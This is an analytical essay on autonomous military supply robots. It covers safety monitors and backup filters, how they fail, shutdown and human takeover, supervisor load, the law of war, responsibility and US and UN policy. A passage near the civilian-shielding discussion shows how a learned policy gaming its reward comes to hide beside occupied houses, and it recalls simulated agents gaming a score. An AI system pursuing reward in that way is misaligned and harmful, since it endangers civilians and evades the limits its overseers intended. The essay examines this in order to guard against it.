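| 0.0 s | 3.5 m | Drive on at 3 m/s | 3.2 m, enough to stop | Passes the action to the wheels |
| 0.1 s | 3.2 m | Drive on at 3 m/s | 2.9 m, too little to stop | Rejects the action and starts the backup |
| 2.1 s | 0.2 m | | | The robot has stopped |

A monitor can also make smaller corrections. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), researchers trained robot policies for a touchdown game. Their filter passes a safe action unchanged and otherwise searches for the closest safe action. It switches to a fallback policy only if the search fails. On the supply run, such a filter could let the robot turn and drive alongside the schoolyard instead of stopping. But the filter relies on a learned estimate of what is safe and a learned fallback, so testers cannot check it just by reading it, as they can with the braking rule.

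Monitors can greatly improve reliability. In *SAFTER* (2026), a navigation policy succeeded in 95.1% of attempts without its filter and 99.7% with it. At those rates, the chance that ten independent attempts all succeed would rise from about 61% to 97%. The tests used the same kind of map as training, so they don't show how much the filter would help in unfamiliar places.

A monitor can also make it easier to show that a failure rate is very low. If the policy commands the robot to cross the line in 1% of runs and the monitor misses 1% of those commands, the robot crosses it in 0.01% of runs. Showing this directly would take about 30,000 runs without a crossing. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the policy and the monitor fail independently, and they will not if both rely on the same faulty position data.

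### Where the monitor fails

Satellite positioning can err by a few metres near buildings, as it did in Wigness and colleagues' trials. If the supply robot is 2 m closer to the schoolyard than its software calculates, it stops 1.8 m past the line, but its log records a correct stop. If mud halves the robot's braking force, it needs 6 m to stop and overshoots the line by 2.8 m. *Enumeration-Guided Training* proves its guarantee for an approximate model of how the system moves, so the guarantee may not hold if the real system moves differently.

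A margin helps, but to allow for mud and a 3 m position error, the monitor would have to start braking the robot 9 m from the line, which could keep it out of a village street altogether. At 1 m/s the margin would be only 3.7 m, though the robot would then spend three times as long in view of drones.

Other failures happen because nobody wrote down a limit that was needed. The line protects the schoolyard but not a family sheltering behind a farmhouse wall 200 m away. If the policy steers the robot to that wall to hide from a drone, every action passes the check.

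Software can help turn written rules into monitors. *LabGuard* (2026) does this for laboratory robots. In simulation, its monitors intervened in at most 0.5% of cases on any task and did not reduce the robots' success. But in the main tests the safety layer itself recorded the violations, so it could not count violations of rules it didn't contain.

Some limits also apply to combinations of conditions. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) puts an external filter around a frozen vision-language-action model, the type of model that Scout AI uses. The hazard is connecting a battery's two terminals, so separate rules for each terminal would miss it. Similarly, a supply robot may stop beside a wall, and it may stop beside people to unload. When it hides from a drone, it should not stop beside a wall that has people behind it, but separate rules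 for walls and people would allow this.

Sometimes the robot has no safe action left. Braking keeps it out of the schoolyard but is a poor backup when a drone is overhead. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) reduces this problem by predicting the results of several backups at once and choosing among those that stay within the limits. The team tested it on a rover moving among pedestrians. A supply robot could compare braking, reversing and turning off the road in the same way, though each prediction covers only a short time ahead.

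If all the backups fail, the software can only try to limit the harm. *FAITH* (2026) describes a test in which a humanoid robot was pushed while standing near boxes that represented a protected area. After a light push, it regained its balance without touching them. When the software finds no safe action, it tries to minimise the predicted peak harm, which for this robot can mean falling away from the boxes. The paper gives no success rate and does not measure the effects of sensor noise or delay. The robot's laser scanner updated ten times a second. At that rate, an FPV drone flying at 20 m/s would travel 2 m between scans.

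On the supply run, the choice might be between letting a drone strike the wounded passenger and swerving into a ditch where soldiers are sheltering. Software can minimise harm in that situation only if someone has already assigned each outcome a number, as in a reward function.

A monitor can also block an action that would have been safe. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that these filters evaluate the main policy through the backup manoeuvre. Suppose the robot could cross a road well ahead of an approaching lorry, but would be hit if it braked halfway. A monitor whose only backup is braking may prevent it from starting. Even a low error rate can cause repeated needless stops. At ten checks a second, a monitor makes 72,000 checks in a two-hour trip, and if it wrongly intervened once in 10,000 checks, it would stop the robot about seven times.

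### Switching the robot off

Operators can shut a robot down remotely only while the link works. An internal shutdown, like the one de Boisboissel proposes, works without the link but needs a trigger. Engineers can base the trigger on signs that the software can measure, such as conflicting readings from two position sensors or a monitor that has overridden the policy 20 times in a minute.

The response can be less drastic than a complete stop. In its manual, the U.S. Department of Defense calls for fielded systems to have options such as automated alerts, disengagement, and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode. A supply robot carrying a passenger might first switch to a simple program that drives it home slowly along its recorded track, and stop only if that program also fails. That program should not share software with the learned policy, or one fault could disable both.

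An enemy who can forge the shutdown command can stop the robot wherever they choose, with the wounded soldier still aboard. Stronger protection against forgery reduces that danger, but it can also lock out friendly soldiers who find the robot beside the road and do not have the code.

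## What remains for human judgement

De Boisboissel argues that leaders need more than a shutdown command. In his view, they must be able to take a robot out of autonomous mode at any time, and the robot must accept orders and counter-orders and report back like any other subordinate. His reasons are that armies do not use equipment they cannot control, and that only a person can give a military action its meaning and take responsibility for it.

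If a ceasefire begins at noon and a supply robot is due to deliver ammunition at ten past, the delivery may be pointless, or it may restart the fighting. Software can predict the arrival time better than an officer can, but it cannot detect that the delivery no longer serves its purpose unless someone has specified that purpose. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, similarly expect people to know more about political implications and changing aims, and software to have precise methods for particular technical problems.

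### Taking back control

Laroche and Reuzeau start from de Boisboissel's account to ask what hazardous civilian industries can learn from military autonomy. They agree that a move away from remote control is inevitable, but doubt that a leader can easily take back control. People can stay in control while a machine processes information or carries out their decisions if they follow the work closely. But if they have handed over the whole task, including the decisions, they return to a mass of "cold" data that they must piece together under pressure.

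A handover therefore works only if

time before harm > time to alert the person + time to understand + time to act

Suppose a robot is driving at 10 km/h when its camera detects a collapsed bridge 60 m ahead. It will reach the edge in about 22 seconds. If the alert takes 5 seconds, the operator needs 40 to understand the situation and the command takes 2, the command will arrive 25 seconds too late. These delays are invented, but whatever the real ones are, the robot can give the operator as long as they need by stopping before it asks. Stopping would not give the operator any more time if the threat were an FPV drone three seconds away.

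The right to retake control "at any time" is thus very useful at a broken bridge but almost useless under drone attack. De Boisboissel also expects stressed leaders to lean towards trusting a machine that feels no stress, and cites a consensus among soldiers that a leader can follow at most seven sources of information, and fewer under fire. Yet a leader is most likely to need to overrule the software when stressed and under fire.

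Laroche and Reuzeau also question whether people will be willing to take over from a machine. Sometimes they have no choice, as when an autopilot disengages because its data conflict. Otherwise someone has to decide to intervene, and they may have reasons not to. Laroche and Reuzeau cite research in which people judged machines by the harm they caused and other people by their intentions. An operator who takes over and then loses the robot will have to explain what they were trying to do, but if they don't intervene, the loss may look like a technical fault. An army can weaken the temptation to do nothing by treating a failure to intervene as a decision too, but it would then have to accept that many interventions will turn out badly.

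Intervention can also come from the wrong person. If a commander can take the controls from an operator at any moment, the person who knows most about the situation may lose them to someone who knows less. Laroche and Reuzeau think that if the company's managers and the prime minister had been able to control the Fukushima plant directly during the nuclear accident, they would probably have pushed aside the local director, Yoshida, and made major mistakes. Laroche and Reuzeau suggest giving certain experts an authority that superiors can override only by openly breaking a rule. This is compatible with de Boisboissel's view that the leader's choice should prevail over the machine's, as long as the leader is not always the most senior officer watching on a screen.

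People who seldom drive a robot will also get worse at driving it. Laroche and Reuzeau conclude that leaders and operators must train with and without the autonomous equipment, and concede that this is very costly. Ukraine's operators still steer nearly every trip, so they do not yet face this problem.

### One supervisor, several robots

Researchers estimate how many robots one person can look after with two measures that Barnes and colleagues describe. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor spends on it when it needs help. In the simplest model,

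number of robots = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

A robot that drives for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of help takes up a quarter of a supervisor's time, so one supervisor could manage four. This assumes that the robots need help in turn. If they need it at random times, the supervisor will often be busy with one robot when another needs help.

| Robots per supervisor | Another also needs help, if each needs it 10% of the time | Another also needs help, if each needs it 25% of the time |
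|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 19% | 44% |
| 4 | 27% | 58% |
| 6 | 41% | 76% |

If four robots each need help a quarter of the time, then when one needs help, it is more likely than not that at least one other does too. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the robots run into trouble independently and ignores the backlog. Fog, jamming or a wave of drones can affect them all at once. Barnes and colleagues likewise object that the two measures help only if supervisors can schedule their attention, which combat seldom allows.

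Their laboratory has studied one possible remedy, a software agent called RoboLeader. It monitors the individual vehicles and proposes changes to the plan, while a person supervises the agent. In the convoy experiments, volunteers in a simulator looked after a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats all around their own vehicle. When something unexpected happened, RoboLeader suggested a new route, and the volunteer had to decide whether to take it.

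Short written explanations of the agent's reasoning helped people avoid relying on the agent when they should not, but unnecessary information made their performance worse. Results also varied with people's video game experience, spatial ability and confidence in their own attention, so the researchers recommend tailoring training and decision aids to the individual. The number of robots that one operator can manage could therefore overload another.

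These experiments are good evidence about approving or refusing a suggestion, which is a narrower task than taking back control of a robot in trouble. The volunteers were already following the convoy, and the agent had prepared the alternative for them. An operator who regains the link to a robot after twenty minutes has neither advantage.

Human approval can also become a formality when the person approving has no time to check and no independent information. Sky News Arabia (2026) describes an officer who receives a target and a time of attack from software and only has to agree. Approval of routes can become a formality too. After accepting forty sensible detours, a dispatcher may accept the next one without looking at the map, even if it goes past a school.

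Barnes and colleagues would therefore divide authority differently depending on the decision. Software can filter information and keep vehicles the right distance apart, while a person normally approves actions with serious consequences. Before the mission, the operator can accept a "contract" that specifies whether the operator or the software has precedence in an emergency. Devitt's advance control directive is a much fuller version of such a contract.

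### A robot that draws fire without shooting

Afghan, the Ukrainian officer, described a division of labour in which robots move and observe by themselves and an operator decides whether to shoot. This arrangement is easy to understand. It also seems to limit the harm from the machine's mistakes, since a wrong turn is usually less serious than a mistaken decision to shoot.

Hiding is the exception. Suppose the robot is on its way out with ammunition and has lost its link. It detects a drone, follows its policy and hides behind the nearest solid wall, which belongs to a farmhouse where a family is sheltering. The drone's pilot attacks the robot, the ammunition explodes and the wall collapses on the family. The robot has not fired a shot, and its choice would score well under a reward function that counts seconds in view.

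The main rules for such a case are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Ukraine and Russia are parties to it. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

A robot full of ammunition is a military objective, but the treaty forbids the pilot to attack it if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If the pilot can see the family, destroying one supply robot may well not be enough to justify the strike. The pilot must respect this limit even if the robot's side has done something wrong.

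Article 57 requires the side using the robot to take "constant care" to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. These include more than attacks, and moving ammunition to the front is one whether or not anyone is driving. Article 58 requires each side to protect civilians under its control from enemy fire. As far as feasible, it must move them away from military objectives, avoid placing such objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. A lone farmhouse is not a densely populated area, so the case depends on the last of these duties.

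Very little was feasible in the three seconds before the strike. A human driver in a cellar, looking through a camera with a narrow view, might have chosen the same wall. A day earlier, the commander could have marked the farmhouse as a place where the robot must not stop, and the designer could have told the commander that the software cannot detect people indoors. Requiring a person to approve each movement would have helped less than either of these steps, because that person would have been in a hurry and unable to see the family.

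The commander may not know which houses are occupied. If one house in ten is, and the robot hides beside a randomly chosen house three times on a trip, the chance that it stops beside a family at least once is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

The treaty requires soldiers to presume, when in doubt, that a person is a civilian and that a dwelling is not in military use. Those presumptions protect people and houses from attack, but a cautious commander could extend the idea and treat every intact house as occupied until someone has checked. The robot would then lose much of the best cover in the village. That may matter little in open country, where it could use culverts and ditches instead, but in a town it could rule out the trip.

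Article 51 separately prohibits using civilians to shield military objectives. Lawyers usually understand shielding to require a purpose, so a commander who did not know about the family has not used them as a shield. The robot has no purposes in the relevant sense, but training could lead it to shelter behind civilians without anyone intending it.

Suppose enemy pilots sometimes hold off when they see civilians. In the recordings used for training, robots beside occupied houses are lost 5% of the time and robots beside empty walls 20% of the time. If the penalty for a loss is 100 points, the average penalty is 5 points beside an occupied house and 20 beside an empty wall, so the policy learns to favor positions near detectable signs of occupation, such as a parked car or chimney smoke. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the same one that led simulated soldiers to keep a teammate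 away from the goal because doing so scored better.

A designer who notices the pattern could subtract 20 points for stopping beside an occupied house, which is enough to make the robot choose the empty wall instead. But if the designer later raises the penalty for a loss to 1,000 points because the robot is carrying a wounded soldier, the penalty is 50 + 20 = 70 points beside the occupied house and 200 beside the empty wall, so the robot stops beside the house again. A fixed limit enforced outside the learned policy would prevent this, but only where the map or the sensors can identify the house.

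Someone who finds in the logs that robots are hiding near civilians, and does nothing about it, is in a different position from a commander who did not know. They are knowingly sending out robots that gain protection from civilians, and it becomes hard to deny that this protection is intended. This is a good reason to record where robots hide as well as whether they survive, since an army that records only survival would reward the learned policy for hiding near civilians.

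The division between movement and force also fails because some uses of force are less dangerous than some movements. For example, firing a net at a drone over an empty field endangers fewer people than parking a vehicle loaded with ammunition against a farmhouse.

### Who answers for the family

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies should not deploy robots whose learning makes their behaviour unpredictable. In his view, fighting a war justly requires someone to answer for each death, and nobody could fairly answer for a death caused by such a robot. It would be unfair to blame the programmers for behaviour the robot learned after they had finished, or the commander for an action nobody could have predicted, and nobody can meaningfully punish the robot.

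In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, Hellström starts from how people assign blame. He introduces the term "autonomous power" for the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that a machine can perform on its own. A landmine is fully autonomous but has very little autonomous power, because it can only explode when triggered. He proposes that the more autonomous power a robot has, the more responsible people hold it, and he expects that the ability to learn will be decisive.

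Some experiments suggest that people can hold machines responsible for mistakes. In a 1995 study that Hellström cites, Friedman and Millett gave people two stories about computer errors, one in which patients received too much radiation and one in which qualified job applicants were rejected. They found that 21% of participants held the computer morally responsible. In 2006 Kim and Hinds had people judge a delivery robot that made mistakes. One version asked a person for confirmation at one stage, and the other decided for itself whether to go on. People blamed the more independent robot more. They also appeared to blame a robot less when it explained what it was doing.

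These studies did not involve soldiers or deaths, and in the first, most people did not hold the computer responsible at all. They also concern only what people are inclined to do. Hellström says that an inclination to blame a robot does not justify blaming it, and that many researchers fear people will use robots to escape responsibility. Together with Laroche and Reuzeau's point about willingness, the findings suggest a practical danger that the more a robot seems to act for itself, the easier it becomes for the people around it to avoid taking responsibility.

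Hellström goes further and suggests that it may make sense to "punish" a robot that changes its behaviour in response to praise and blame. This seems doubtful, because the soldiers in the cover-taking simulation lost a fraction of a point at every step and nobody would call that punishment. Lowering the robot's score may stop it from choosing that wall again, which is worth doing, but the family's relatives are owed an account from someone who could have acted differently.

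He also considers whether a society could accept responsibility collectively, as it does for road traffic. People die because of speed limits and road designs that save money, and usually no individual is held responsible, because the public accepts the risk for the benefits. The comparison is weaker for a robot in a war, because most people exposed to the risks of traffic also use the roads. The family in the farmhouse may gain nothing from the delivery, and if they live on the other side of the front, they had no say in accepting the risk.

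A more promising reply to Sparrow is that people keep duties that they can carry out in advance, even if they cannot predict what the robot will do at a given moment. De Boisboissel assigns such duties to designers, leaders and operators. Applied to the farmhouse, they might look like this:

| Who | Duty | A failure in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Restrict the robot to the tasks and surroundings it was made for | Supplying it for use in villages without warning that it cannot detect people indoors |
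| Commander | Plan the mission with the machine in mind, and set its limits | Letting it hide beside any wall on an old map |
| Operator | Ask before activation whether this use is appropriate | Knowing that a family had returned and sending the robot anyway |

Each failure is an ordinary kind of negligence that an inquiry could establish from documents and messages. Blaming one person also need not reduce another's blame. Hellström points out that a superior who gives an order remains responsible for its consequences, and the subordinate who follows it may too.

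If all three did their duty but the family came back ten minutes after the last check, perhaps nobody is to blame for this death. Sparrow would count that as a reason not to send the robot. But the same can happen with an artillery shell or a careful human driver, and few people conclude that armies must not use either. His argument is strongest when the robot's unpredictability causes the harm, and in those cases it matters how much the commander knew about the risk.

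A commander may not know what will happen on a given trip but can still know how often something goes wrong. If tests show that a robot shelters beside an occupied house on one trip in 200, the officer who sends it has accepted that rate and can fairly be asked to defend it. The rate may look small to someone who sends two robots a day. But if software drove all of Ukraine's roughly thousand daily supply and evacuation trips, robots would shelter beside occupied houses about five times a day, so whoever approves the robot for the whole army bears more responsibility than any single operator.

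This reply depends on the testing, and it fails if the robot changes afterwards. A commander cannot accept a known error rate for software that has learned something new since it was tested. Sparrow is right to that extent, and his argument is best read as a case against deploying robots whose error rates nobody has measured.

### Learning software and the trigger

The same reasoning supports a stricter rule for weapons, that self-learning software should never trigger one. A shot cannot be taken back, and a person who authorises software that keeps changing is responsible for behaviour they have not seen. De Boisboissel adds that leaders must supervise a machine's learning before regular use and keep control of it over time, which is hardly possible if the machine relearns between attacks.

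Ratel Robotics' net launcher detects drones with a learned neural network. A ban on all learned software would prohibit it, along with most detectors good enough to pick out a small drone. If the ban covered only software that is still learning, the launcher would be allowed as long as engineers had frozen its network. This narrower ban seems better supported, because a weapon that is still learning changes after people have approved it.

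There is a case for letting frozen software fire without human approval. If attacks arrive faster than people can respond, a force that waits for approval cannot defend itself in time. De Boisboissel accepts automatic fire against saturating attacks, in air or submarine combat, and in areas closed to all people, provided it is limited in time and space. He would still have a military leader decide when to switch the mode on, and so prefers to call such weapons semi-autonomous. Under the American definition they would be autonomous, because no operator selects the individual target.

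Barnes and colleagues describe a compromise for incoming missiles, in which the operator can override the system until a critical moment, after which the system fires by itself. This keeps a person involved for as long as they can usefully intervene, but it assumes that the operator can tell a missile from an aircraft in the time available, which the Patriot crews could not always do.

Phalanx, the naval gun, avoids much of that problem through geography. Hellström explains that it may fire on its own only inside a "kill box", a set space where no civilians are allowed. The gun then hardly needs to distinguish civilians from soldiers. He doubts that the method will carry over to robots that move about freely, and a calculation shows why. If an armed robot needs an area of radius *r* free of civilians and drives a distance *L* in a straight line, the area that someone has to keep clear is

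*A* = π*r*² + 2*rL*

If civilians must be kept at least 100 m from a robot, a stationary robot needs a cleared area of about 0.03 km², while one on a 10 km supply run needs 2.03 km², about 65 times as much. An armed robot may need a larger radius, since a machine-gun bullet travels much farther than 100 m. An army could keep civilians away from one crossroads for a night, but is much less likely to manage it along a whole road.

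The case for automatic fire is fairly strong for a gun at a fixed position at sea or behind a fence, and weak for the same gun on a moving robot near houses. The case for an automatic net is somewhere between, because a net that misses does not fly on for a kilometre, as a bullet can. Speed does not justify letting the software select people as targets in any of these cases, because there is usually time for a human to decide about a person near the road, unlike a drone in its final dive.

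### The American directive and the UN talks

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people think it does. Michael Horowitz, who then headed the responsible Pentagon office, told reporters when the revision came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but sets requirements (Breaking Defense, 2023).

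The central requirement of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security notes that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition. In 2016 the United States told the UN that it was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. A person need not control the weapon constantly, but those who authorise and operate it must follow the law of war, the safety rules and military doctrine.

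Leaving the required level of human judgement vague has some merit, because a single level would be too strict for a gun at sea or too lax for one in a village. But the vagueness also makes it hard for an officer to tell whether a given arrangement complies. For example, a commander who approved a corridor at six in the morning and a dispatcher who approves forty detours an hour could both claim to have exercised judgement.

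According to the Arms Control Association, a June 2026 draft from the US Senate's armed services committee would put the phrase into law. It would require, among other things, that people can supervise and stop the system, that manual control remains possible if it fails, and that it keeps records of its target selection data and logic. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. The records required by the Senate text would give investigators evidence to examine after an accident, but the text does not solve the problem of an operator who is able to intervene but does not understand the situation.

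The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the update by 3 September, but no new edition appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest available. Senator Gallego, who objected to the haste, says the 2023 text ensures that weapons operate within geographical limits and that people can stop their use. He asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in host countries.

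NDTV reports that the US targeting doctrine revised in April includes the statement that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", and a warning about serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official said in response that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are consistent if the doctrine is describing the future and the official was describing the present.

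In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey on how closely the Pentagon follows its 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is separate from the directive. It surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least initial steps, but four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the memo. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Still, a robot whose failure rate changes with the mud and the season needs monitoring after delivery.

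The parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first adopted a mandate to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013. In 2023, the UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty. States missed that target, and the instrument that UN member states agreed in November to develop may not be binding. No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons, though the general law of war applies to them.

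US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people must take part in military decisions involving AI, and that advanced systems should not decide independently on major operations. Supply runs would presumably not count as major operations, but Sky News Arabia points out that the statements did not define the term and included no written agreement or means of verification.

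All these rules concern weapons or large decisions, so none of them covers an unarmed supply robot. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. The rules would then cover that software as well as the drone, but they still wouldn't cover a robot that only hides beside a house.

Additional Protocol I does apply to that robot, because it regulates how an army conducts its operations, whatever equipment it uses. But its duties are general, and someone has to turn them into instructions about particular walls and villages. In the United States, that work could fall to the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare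 Command* that the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Until such a headquarters writes a rule on where an unarmed robot may hide, the officer who plans the supply run has to decide.
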